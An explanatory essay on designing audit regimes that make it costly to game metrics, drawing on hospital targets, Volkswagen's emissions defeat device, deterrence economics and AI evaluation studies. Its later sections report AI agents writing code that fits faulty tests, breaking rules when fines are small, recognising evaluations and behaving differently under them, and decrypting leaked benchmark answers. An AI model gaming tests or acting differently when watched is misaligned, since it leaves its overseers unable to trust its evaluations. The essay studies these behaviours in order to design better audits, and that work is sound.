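# Designing audits that make it expensive to game a metric

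## What does it mean to game a metric, and what can an audit do about it?

Regulators, customers and the public often have to judge an organisation on things they cannot observe, such as how clean a factory's exhaust is, how fast a hospital treats its patients or how safely an AI system behaves. They use a number instead. A verification metric is a measured quantity used as evidence that a claim is true or that someone has met a legal requirement. The company, agency or AI system being judged is the auditee. An auditor checks the number, and a regulator or buyer then relies on the result, usually without seeing the underlying evidence.

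An auditee that benefits from a good number can improve what the number is meant to measure, or it can game the metric by improving only the number. An audit regime is the set of rules for what is measured, when and by whom, how much error is tolerated, and what consequences follow. Its designers want gaming to leave the auditee worse off than honest compliance would.

"Audit" has many meanings, especially in AI. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) sorts assessments by scope, from open-ended exploration to checking one precise fact, and by independence, from a developer's own staff to outsiders with no contract. Audits of a verification metric are narrow in scope. Bogen's example is a New York City law that requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific measure of bias. Such audits let people compare companies, but they are poor at finding kinds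 of discrimination that the measure doesn't cover.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from British monetary policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that as an economist at the Bank of England he helped estimate how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one reason to drop direct limits on lending, since it implied that interest rates alone could control the money supply. In 1972 and 1973 the broad money supply grew far faster than the relationship predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to banks that the reform had freed to compete. They offered such high deposit rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

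A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, stayed predictable throughout. In other countries, too, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. Goodhart summarized this in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management*: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase that omits "tend to".

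The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made a related point a year earlier, in a conference paper later issued as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to falsify it, and the more likely it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...". The second claim, that the work suffers as well as the number, goes beyond Goodhart. In Texarkana, contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to items on it. Police forces under pressure to solve more crimes offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to old burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

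Campbell also noticed that people trusted Chicago's election results less than its census, even though the elections had elaborate protections against fraud and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while census figures had until recently decided very little. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana teaching, and Campbell urged researchers to study how such corruption comes to light and to build the features that expose it into institutions.

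### Four responses to the same target

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) uses the example of a loan applicant to distinguish honest improvement from gaming. Honest improvement changes the applicant's true features, for example by earning a qualification, while gaming changes only what the lender observes, for example by overstating savings. It helps to separate gaming that stays within the rules from false reports and from tampering with the measuring instrument, because each leaves different traces.

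English hospitals and ambulance services in the early 2000s provide examples of nearly all of these. The government published star ratings based on targets, and managers who missed the targets risked their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports changes that look like real improvement. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By spring 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, and the National Audit Office found evidence that patients were more satisfied.

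The same pressure also led some hospitals to game their targets within the rules, in ways that can leave every reported figure accurate. Hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the period when officials measured waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

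A milder form is to stay just inside the legal limit. In *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, Xufeng He (2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learn from experience which strategies pay. When a vague rule was replaced with a precise one that a computer could apply, the share of firms operating just inside the limit rose from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, and harm to consumers also rose. Whether these firms are gaming the rule or simply complying depends on whether the limit is only a proxy for careful conduct or everything below it is acceptable.

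False reporting means changing the record without changing the work or how it is measured. In a third of ambulance services, inspectors found evidence that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Graphs of the altered times showed a spike around eight minutes, where accurate times would tail off unevenly. Bevan and Hood also compare official and patient-reported figures for the share of emergency patients seen within four hours in 2004–05, which were 96 per cent and 77 per cent. That gap is weaker evidence, since patients misjudge waits and many hospitals had old recording systems.

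Tampering with an instrument corrupts a reading before it is recorded. According to a court summary on the legal portal InforMEA, in 2016 a group in the Chinese city of Xi'an used a key and a memorised password to enter an air-quality station, and stuffed its samplers with cotton yarn. The station then transmitted false readings every hour. A routine audit found that the readings were unusually low, and comparison with nearby stations provided evidence of tampering. Over three hours one evening, the station's reading for coarse particles fell by 41 per cent, while nearby stations recorded an average rise of 14 per cent. Five people went to prison for the tampering.

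Volkswagen's diesel fraud fits these categories awkwardly. The company's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test ended. The test equipment gave accurate readings, but the engine ran differently in normal driving. The fraud is closest to tampering, since the company corrupted what the instrument sampled.

An official who sees only that a hospital has met its target cannot tell which of these has happened. In England, much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and no one could say how much of the improvement was genuine. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checking there an "audit hole". An auditor who recalculates a figure from the original records can catch a false report, but will miss cotton in a sampler, because the cotton makes the original records wrong. A second instrument can expose the cotton.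 Neither check will catch the cancelled eye appointments. To catch those, the designer has to change what the regime measures.

### In AI, the model can respond as well as the company

An AI model can adapt to a test, much as people in a hospital can game a target. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) describes this risk at two levels. Developers can deliberately build a system that behaves differently under test, as Volkswagen did. A model can also come to fit the test without anyone planning it, because training pushes it towards whatever gets a high score, and some models can recognise a test (called evaluation awareness). *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses a case from July 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation mounted an attack, and links their behaviour to their beliefs about whether the scorer checked where answers came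 from.

A model can adapt to an evaluation without any employee intending it. Gasser and his co-authors write that nothing stands between an evaluation and the model's adaptation to it, which is too strong for an audit whose questions and results never reach the people who train the model. Unintended adaptation still complicates enforcement, because a fine can deter a company's managers but has no direct effect on a model. The regime therefore has to give the developer a reason to look for gaming that no employee intended.

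### The parts of an audit regime

Suppose a law requires a chatbot's developer to report how often the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a poison, and sets a minimum of 95 per cent. The developer tests 1,000 such requests, and the chatbot refuses 900, or 90 per cent. The developer could retrain the model until it refuses these requests however people phrase them. It could train the model on only those 1,000 requests. It could remove 60 of the 100 failures as "faulty questions" and report 900 refusals out of 940, or 95.7 per cent. Or it could connect the auditor's account to a stricter model than the public gets.

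The designer of the regime has seven things to set, and each can make some of those moves harder.

| Part of the regime | One possible setting | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Refusals of dangerous requests, and helpful answers to harmless ones | A chatbot that refuses almost everything |
| What to disclose | The topics and the 95 per cent minimum, but not the wording of the requests | Training on the test itself |
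| Cadence: how often audits happen and how their dates are chosen | Four audits a year, one of them unannounced | A stricter model that appears only in audit week |
| Tolerance: the gap between reported and verified values that an audit lets pass | Two percentage points | Accusations over chance differences between two honest tests |
| Channels: separate sources of evidence | The auditor's own test, a sample of real conversations, a confidential line for staff | A special version for the auditor |
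| Choice and pay of the auditor | The regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a levy on all developers | An auditor who needs the developer's goodwill to keep the contract |
| Penalties | A fine and a retest for a gap beyond the tolerance; suspension of sales for a falsified report | Fines that the developer treats as a running cost |

The choice of metric can limit what an audit achieves. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, treat audit metrics as "security objects", meaning that a designer should assume someone will attack them. They consider a platform that must keep the average harm score of its recommendations, as assigned by software, below a set level. The platform can swap a hateful post for a rewording that is just as hateful but scores lower. In their invented catalogue of posts, every harmful message has at least one version that scores 0.85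 or more, but one reworded version scores only 0.10. If the average score must not exceed 0.20, the upper bound on the share of harmful posts is 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 200 per cent, so a feed made up entirely of harmful posts could in principle pass.

They fix this by giving every version of a message the highest score any version receives. The ceiling then becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.85, about 23.5 per cent, however the platform rewords the message. For the chatbot, the equivalent would be to count a request as refused only if the model refuses every rewording the auditor tries. The guarantee holds only if the auditor has grouped the versions correctly, and it does not cover rewordings outside the published scheme.

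The other settings involve trade-offs too. Outside auditors have more credibility than a developer's own staff, as Bogen points out, but they often lack the access to verify the data they receive. She also wants the consequences of a finding fixed in advance, because she has seen developers dismiss findings and carry on. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti treat the chance of detection and the size of the penalty as separate choices, although someone deciding whether to cheat responds only to their product.

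*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would subject published safety research to random spot-audits, independent checks of claims drawn by lottery, and a public channel for corrections. The lottery keeps the journal or conference from choosing which claims are checked. The proposal is meant only to make hollow compliance riskier.

### Why a better test does not settle the matter

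When people learn to game a test, the usual response is to write a harder one. AI developers have done this repeatedly with benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which they compare models. After questions from public benchmarks leaked into training data, as OpenAI disclosed for GPT-4, researchers responded with questions that were harder, kept secret or changed often. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary, but call it "a first-order solution to a second-order problem". Developers have the same reasons to optimise for the new test as for the old one, so it eventually becomes unreliable too. An overseer who treats each failure as a fault in one test doesn't learn why tests keep failing.

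They call this the measurement trap, and their remedy is to oversee the tests themselves. An oversight body would continually check whether scores still track the behaviour they once did. It would watch for sudden perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and gains on tests that do not show up in use. It would report several metrics separately instead of merging them into one grade, and every major test would expire unless someone revalidated it. Their example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which was launched with a misshapen mirror because the device used to check the mirror was itself misaligned and nobody had made an effective independent cross-check.

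The essay argues from cases and analogies. Xufeng He's simulation is a small test of part of that argument, using payoffs that were chosen rather than measured. When the regulator kept revising its threshold and audit rate in response to what it saw, the model's harm index fell slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194, and the share of firms at the edge of the rule barely changed. When the regulator also randomised its audits and intervened on signs of actual harm, the index fell to 0.177 on the same audit budget. Most of that gain came from intervening on signs of harm. The index rose to 0.197 without those interventions, but only to 0.179 without the randomisation. Even under the full design, firms chose edge strategies 80 per cent of the time, down from 87.

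That fits the claim that revising a rule is not enough. It gives less support to the essay's stronger claim that every metric must decay under sufficient pressure, which goes further than Goodhart's "tend to". The right date for a sunset clause also depends on how fast a test decays, which depends on what an auditee stands to gain by gaming the test and what gaming it would require. The essay doesn't estimate either.

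## What makes gaming expensive?

An auditee deciding whether to game a metric compares what it would save with what it would risk. The usual way to quantify that risk comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

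The expected punishment is the probability of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. A company with a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine loses $100,000 on average, so if it cares only about averages, it will cheat whenever cheating saves more than that. Becker adds that better-paid legal work reduces crime, because offenders have more to give up, and that offenders switch between offences as the punishment for each changes. Both points matter for audits, since an auditee can usually choose to comply honestly and often has several ways to cheat.

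### The price of each route

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti build these choices into their model of a lender and a loan applicant. Each thing the applicant can fake, such as income or assets, is a separate route to the loan, with its own price:

Price of a route = effort of faking + (detection probability × loss on detection)

The loss includes any penalty and also the loan that the applicant forfeits. The applicant compares the prices of all the routes with the cost of honest improvement and takes the cheapest option. To stop gaming on a route, the lender therefore needs a detection probability of at least:

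(cost of honest improvement − effort of faking) ÷ loss on detection

In one example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant whose score is too low to get it. Earning a credential would raise the score honestly at a cost of 0.6, while faking assets would cost 0.2 and faking income 0.3. A detected faker loses the loan and pays a penalty worth another 1, for a total loss of 2. To make faking no better than earning the credential, the lender needs a detection probability of (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.20 for assets and (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.15 for income, so the measure that is easier to fake needs more auditing.

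| Detection probability for assets | Detection probability for income | Price of faking assets | Price of faking income | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Fake assets |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Fake assets |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Fake income |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Honest improvement, at 0.6, is no dearer than faking |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Honest improvement |

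In the third row, the lender audits assets hard enough to stop anyone faking them, but the applicant fakes income instead. The applicant switches once the detection probability for assets passes 0.05, well below 0.20, because faking assets then costs more than 0.3 and faking income costs less. Auditing assets more than that doesn't affect whether this applicant cheats.

The detection probability is the share of claims that the lender inspects multiplied by the chance that an inspection exposes a fake. If inspections expose only half of the fakes, the lender has to inspect 40 per cent of asset claims to reach a detection probability of 0.20.

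The lender can also change the other numbers. If the credential cost 0.5 instead of 0.6, detection probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10 would be enough, which is similar to Becker's better-paid legal work. If the lender gave the asset figure twice as much weight, a smaller lie would be enough, so the effort of faking would halve to 0.1 and the detection probability would have to rise to 0.25. Most earlier models of this problem left out auditing, which led to the advice to give a fakeable measure less weight or drop it. That discards information about honest applicants that a lender can keep by auditing. The benefit of auditing can't exceed the value of that information, so a weak measure may not be worth auditing.

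Deterring gaming does not always produce improvement. A loan applicant who stops faking will give up if honest improvement costs more than the loan is worth. A pollution regulator might accept the closure of a factory that can't meet the limit, but a hospital regulator probably would not want a hospital to close.

### When auditees have different routes

A regulator usually faces many auditees, and they can't all cheat in the same ways. To deter an auditee, the regulator has to prevent it from profiting from any of the ways it can cheat. Suppose four companies report on four measures, A, B, C and D. The first company can fake A or B, the second B or C, the third A or C, and the fourth C or D. Deterring companies from faking a measure requires a detection probability of 0.5 on that measure, and the regulator has enough inspectors for probabilities totaling 1.5.

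Spreading the inspectors evenly gives each measure 0.375 and deters nobody. Putting them all on A, B and C deters three companies, while putting them on A, B and D deters only one. A regulator with four measures can try every combination, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

The problem is hard because it combines overlapping routes with a fixed total of inspections. It becomes tractable if the regulator can buy as many inspections as it likes at a set price, because closing one route always makes closing the others more worthwhile. This is a reason to let an audit agency buy extra inspections when it needs them, although the gain is small for a regime that audits only a few measures.

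Allocating inspections is simpler when each auditee has only one way to game. The regulator should add inspections where a slightly higher detection probability would deter the most harmful gaming. Adding them to the measure with the biggest fakes may be a mistake if those fakes are so profitable that a few more inspections would deter none of them.

### Why more auditing can do harm

Audits sometimes flag honest people by mistake. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse this with a simpler population, in which some applicants already qualify and the rest can only fake or give up. Suppose half of the applicants qualify, faking costs 0.2, the loss on detection is 2, and the audit wrongly flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it catches fakers. Without audits, every unqualified applicant fakes, and the lender makes the right decision half the time.

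As the detection probability rises towards 0.40, the lender catches more fakers and its accuracy climbs to 68 per cent. At 0.40, faking stops being worthwhile, the unqualified applicants give up, and accuracy jumps to 98 per cent. Further auditing deters nobody else and only produces more false accusations, so accuracy would fall to 95 per cent at a detection probability of 1. If the audit made more errors and the penalties were harsher, honest applicants would stop applying too. For example, if the audit flagged them half as often as fakers and the loss were 4, they would leave once the detection probability passed 0.50.

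The peak is this sharp only because every faker in the example has the same costs. When a penalty hurts some auditees more than others, the best uniform audit rate generally deters those with the most to lose, while the rest keep gaming the metric. Some remaining gaming therefore doesn't prove that a regime has failed. Becker likewise asks how many offences a society should permit, since catching offenders costs money.

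False accusations also weaken deterrence. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks that reward independent providers for services such as data storage or wireless coverage, and that take part of a provider's deposit when it fails an audit. Honest providers sometimes fail as well, so what deters cheating is the gap between the two failure rates. The loss has to be at least:

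gain from cheating ÷ (failure rate of cheats − failure rate of honest providers)

Suppose cheating gains a provider 0.4. If audits fail 20 per cent of cheats and no honest providers, a penalty of 2 for failing is enough to offset that gain. If audits also fail 10 per cent of honest providers, the penalty has to be 4. If both groups fail equally often, no penalty works, because a provider doesn't reduce its risk of failing by becoming honest. The designer has to set the penalty for the worst case, which is the kind of cheating with the largest gain relative to the difference between its failure rate and that of honest providers.

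### Severe penalties or more detection?

A detection probability of 0.20 with a loss of 2 gives a cheat the same expected loss as a probability of 0.05 with a loss of 8, but the second audit is cheaper to run. Becker reached a similar conclusion about law enforcement. Police and courts cost money, while a fine costs society almost nothing, because one person's payment is another's income. If offenders cared only about their expected loss, the cheapest policy would be to catch almost nobody and impose enormous fines. Becker suggests that pressure to save on policing may explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century English law combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture.

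Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a lender and a social planner would make different choices here. The lender pays for inspections and loses good customers to false accusations, and it can reduce both by inspecting less and punishing more. The planner also counts the harm to honest people who receive the penalty, which the model assumes grows faster than the penalty itself. If the harm grows with the square of the loss, the planner's best loss is:

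√(2(qα + c) ÷ κqα)

Here q is the share of honest applicants, α is how often the audit flags an honest applicant relative to a faker, c is the cost of inspection, and κ is the weight on the harm. The formula doesn't include the gain from faking. A larger gain requires more detection but leaves the penalty unchanged.

If c equals qα and κ is 1, the best loss is 2, and deterring the asset fraud in the earlier example takes a detection probability of 0.20. A lender that could impose a loss of up to 8 would choose 8, with a detection probability of 0.05. It would accuse a quarter as many honest applicants, but each accusation would do 16 times as much harm, so total harm would be four times as great. This argument is weaker if a successful appeal fully compensates the accused, a possibility the model leaves out.

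Becker gives two further reasons to doubt extreme penalties. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so raising the penalty can make punishment less likely. Offenders may also respond more to the odds than to the punishment. In American data on seven serious crimes, a change in the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the same percentage change in the sentence. Becker infers that these offenders liked risk. If companies respond the same way, inspecting more will deter them better than fining more, even if the expected fine is the same.

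### How design choices raise the price

Most choices in an audit regime affect one of three terms: effort, detection or loss. The table lists the intended effect of each feature.

| Design feature | Term it mainly raises | How |
|---|---|---|
| A metric that is hard to fool | Effort | The auditee has to change more to get the same score |
| Secret test questions | Effort | The auditee can't prepare for those questions alone |
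| Frequent or random inspections | Detection and effort | There are more chances to find a fake, and the auditee has to keep it up between audits |
| A narrow tolerance | Detection | Smaller fakes show up, along with more honest errors |
| Several independent channels | Effort and detection | The auditee has to fool every source of evidence |
| Red teams, who look for failures by acting as an adversary | Detection | They can find kinds of gaming that routine checks miss |
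| Rotation of auditors | Detection | A new auditor may find what the last one overlooked |
| Checks on auditors, such as unannounced repeat measurements | Detection | Auditors have less opportunity to skip or invent inspections |
| Fines, suspensions and lost contracts | Loss | The auditee has more to lose |
| Help with compliance | None of the three | Honest improvement becomes cheaper, so gaming saves less |

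### Capped penalties and misjudged odds

In theory, a large enough penalty could deter gaming at almost any detection probability, but laws limit fines, and a company can't pay more than it owns. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a method for checking companies that fine-tune language models for customers, calculates what an auditor would need. If a company keeps the gain from cheating only when the auditor misses it, the penalty has to exceed the gain multiplied by (1 − P) ÷ P, where P is the detection probability.

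An auditor who replays 10 of 200 records at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding a single false one, so the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to deter cheating. With five false records, the multiple falls to 3.38, and with ten it falls to 1.45. If the law limits the penalty to the size of the gain, the auditor has to catch more than half of all cheats, and if the limit is three times the gain, more than a quarter. Gaming that involves only a few false records is therefore the hardest to deter with a capped fine.

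Losing future income can make getting caught more expensive for a provider without a larger fine. In Qazi's model, a provider that fails an audit drops to a lower tier and earns less until it has passed several more audits. This threat works only on providers that expect to stay and that value later income.

The price also depends on what the auditee believes. An applicant who thinks the detection probability for fake assets is 0.10, when it is 0.20, will put the price of faking at 0.4 instead of 0.6, and will cheat. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that applicants who don't know the audit rate will guess too low, so in their analysis hiding the rate can't improve deterrence. They don't consider applicants who guess too high, who would cheat less than if they knew the rate.

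Regulators rarely know what faking costs, and they can't observe the cheating they deter. They can learn by trying different audit rates, but this is slow. In the hardest single-route case that Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse, the average loss from choosing the wrong rate shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving the loss takes eight times as many rounds. Their main model also assumes that large fakes are no easier to detect than small ones. If large fakes are easier to detect, an applicant may do best by telling several small lies, and the simple price list no longer applies.

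A fine can encourage the behaviour it is meant to stop. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) cites a well-known study of daycare centres, where late pick-ups rose after the centres introduced a fine. The usual explanation is that parents came to see the fine as the price of permission to be late. The cost model cannot account for this because it leaves out any intrinsic reluctance to break a rule.

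### What is a penalty to an AI model?

Okamoto and colleagues looked for the daycare effect in AI. They had 12 language models act as a company's purchasing assistant, under a rule that large purchases must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, its compliance fell to 34 per cent. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, compliance returned to 100 per cent.

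Two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, complied every time, even with the small fine. When the rule was worded more softly and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8 to 92 per cent if the prompt mentioned that another company had paid a fine. In all these cases the company would pay the fine, so the experiment shows that some models weigh costs on a user's behalf, but not that a penalty on the model itself can deter it.

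*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) provides a more direct test, using a simulated town where agents running on Grok models could report and punish crimes such as theft and assault. In one study, an agent whose prompt had steered it towards crime received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the sanctioned agent's next crime across that study was one simulated hour. More reliable proof of guilt went with fewer crimes in four of five paired runs. No run had any crimes when the software refused harmful actions in advance. In the cost model, refusal makes the effort of offending infinite, so it doesn't depend on the agent caring about the consequences. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, and a prompt that encourages crime is a hard test for sanctions.

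Warning models that they may be caught has had mixed results. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave coding agents tasks that each had one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, each time by writing code to fit the faulty test. When the prompt said that an AI reviewer would check the session for cheating, the number fell to 8. A plain instruction not to write special code for tests cut it to 1.

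Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used similar tasks and told some agents that a human auditor would review every change. Across the five models in the planned test, the notice had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. In an unplanned breakdown by model, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 per cent of episodes without the notice and 75 per cent with it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed. Threatening the models with shutdown to pressure them to succeed did not change how often they cheated. In a later test, with a sentence instructing them to follow the specification and leave a contradictory test failing, the models cheated in none of the 280 episodes. *CheatBench* (2026), which compares nine agents, found no less cheating in episodes where the agent said it suspected that its honesty was being tested.

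The simplest explanation is that a monitoring notice works mainly by conveying what the user wants, which a clear instruction does better. Some of the cheating on these tasks may have come from misreading contradictory instructions. Either way, an audit designer can't assume that doubling the probability of detection will affect a model the way it would affect a company.

The cost model still applies to the developer. Suppose a thorough search for gaming by its own models costs 0.3, and undiscovered gaming carries a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 2. The expected loss is 0.4, so a search that reliably finds and fixes the problem is worth paying for. But if the law penalises only deliberate gaming, a developer that never looks avoids that loss, and not looking becomes its cheapest option.

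## Should the auditee know what will be tested?

If a regulator publishes its full criteria, honest companies can plan for them, and a company that fails can check the auditor's work and appeal. But publishing them also makes gaming easier, because a dishonest company then knows exactly what to optimise and what it can neglect.

A regulator can decide separately whether to disclose the rule, such as a limit on pollution per mile; the method, such as an instrument attached to the exhaust; and the draw, which is the set of cars, roads or questions that the auditor uses on one occasion. In a driving test, for example, learners usually know the rule and the method but not the draw, which is the route.

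### How Volkswagen recognised the test

When Volkswagen was planning its diesel cars for the American market in the mid-2000s, the pollutants measured, the test procedure and the limits were all public. A manufacturer certified a new model by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a published cycle that set the car's speed second by second. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, could not exceed 0.07 grams per mile. In the statement of facts filed with its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that managers had realised they could not build a diesel that both met the American standards and attracted enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software to recognise when a car was being tested.

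According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation from September 2015, the software monitored steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. On rollers, a car speeds up and slows down while nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the engine ran with its full emission controls. Otherwise the software switched to a setting that weakened them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag and colleagues analysed the engine software and found that it also stored curves of distance against time for known test cycles. It treated a drive as a test as long as the car's progress stayed close to one of those curves.

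The discovery came from testing cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with portable equipment that sampled the exhaust. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory.

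Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. According to the statement of facts, the company's updates in this period made the software better at recognising tests by adding a check on the steering wheel's angle. California tested the updated cars and found they still exceeded the limit on the road. The company confessed only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

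The test here was vulnerable because it was fixed and looked unlike driving, not because the limit was published. Keeping the speed cycle secret would have defeated the stored curves, but not the steering-wheel check, which worked in any test on rollers. A week after its notice, the American agency told manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions found in normal driving, and an official told reporters that companies did not need to know what the extra tests were. The European Union added a road test in 2017. It published ranges for conditions such as temperature and altitude but did not fix the route, and it allowed emissions above the laboratory limit by a set tolerance.

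### Private questions and public leaderboards

A benchmark's hidden answers tend to leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) concerns BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Its answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model taking the test could find them in its search results. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

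A test can also be secret from the public but not from the auditee. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI, which had funded Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, had access to most of the problems and solutions. Even without such access, an auditor who tests a model on the developer's servers must send the questions there, and the developer can keep them. A private test set therefore becomes less secret each time an auditor uses it, unless a contract or a sealed computer prevents the developer from reading it.

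Secret questions don't help if the auditee can choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, so developers can't know the questions in advance. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The version that ranked second on the public leaderboard was tuned for conversation and differed from the model Meta released.

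Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation), the best of 27 equal versions would score about 20 points above its true level. New votes after publication would gradually remove the effect of that luck, but the developer would keep what it had learned about voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena's contests, which the companies could use to tune their models. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. The study's recommendations include capping the number of private versions and ending the withdrawal of scores, neither of which requires more secrecy about the questions.

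### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen had to write software to detect tests, but a language model can learn to detect them from its training data, which includes a lot of text about how people test language models. Researchers have measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in several ways, and the measurements don't always agree.

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of models taking tests from 333 records of models doing real work. For each record, each model answered up to five questions that had been chosen because they worked well for that model. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76, for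 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. A 2025 benchmark with 1,000 records and nine models found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

These figures depend on the records used. In a comparison of six models, all six rated records of Claude Opus 4.5's work as the most realistic, and which model produced a record accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in ratings. The real records came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

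IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. The model may not have been considering whether it was being tested in the other interactions, so the gap doesn't prove concealment. But an auditor who only searches transcripts for such remarks could miss many cases in which a model recognises a test.

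In Anthropic's audits, an investigator also examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the results: 43 per cent of audit transcripts reached the threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's result.

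Other researchers have measured the effect on behaviour, which doesn't always run in the same direction. In November 2026, peralice gave models a coding task designed to tempt them to cheat, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. If it holds more widely, an audit that the auditee can recognise as one could miss four-fifths of the cheating.

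OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also voiced wrong guesses about the test's purpose most often. Hiding the purpose of a test can therefore distort the result too, because the model may act on a wrong guess.

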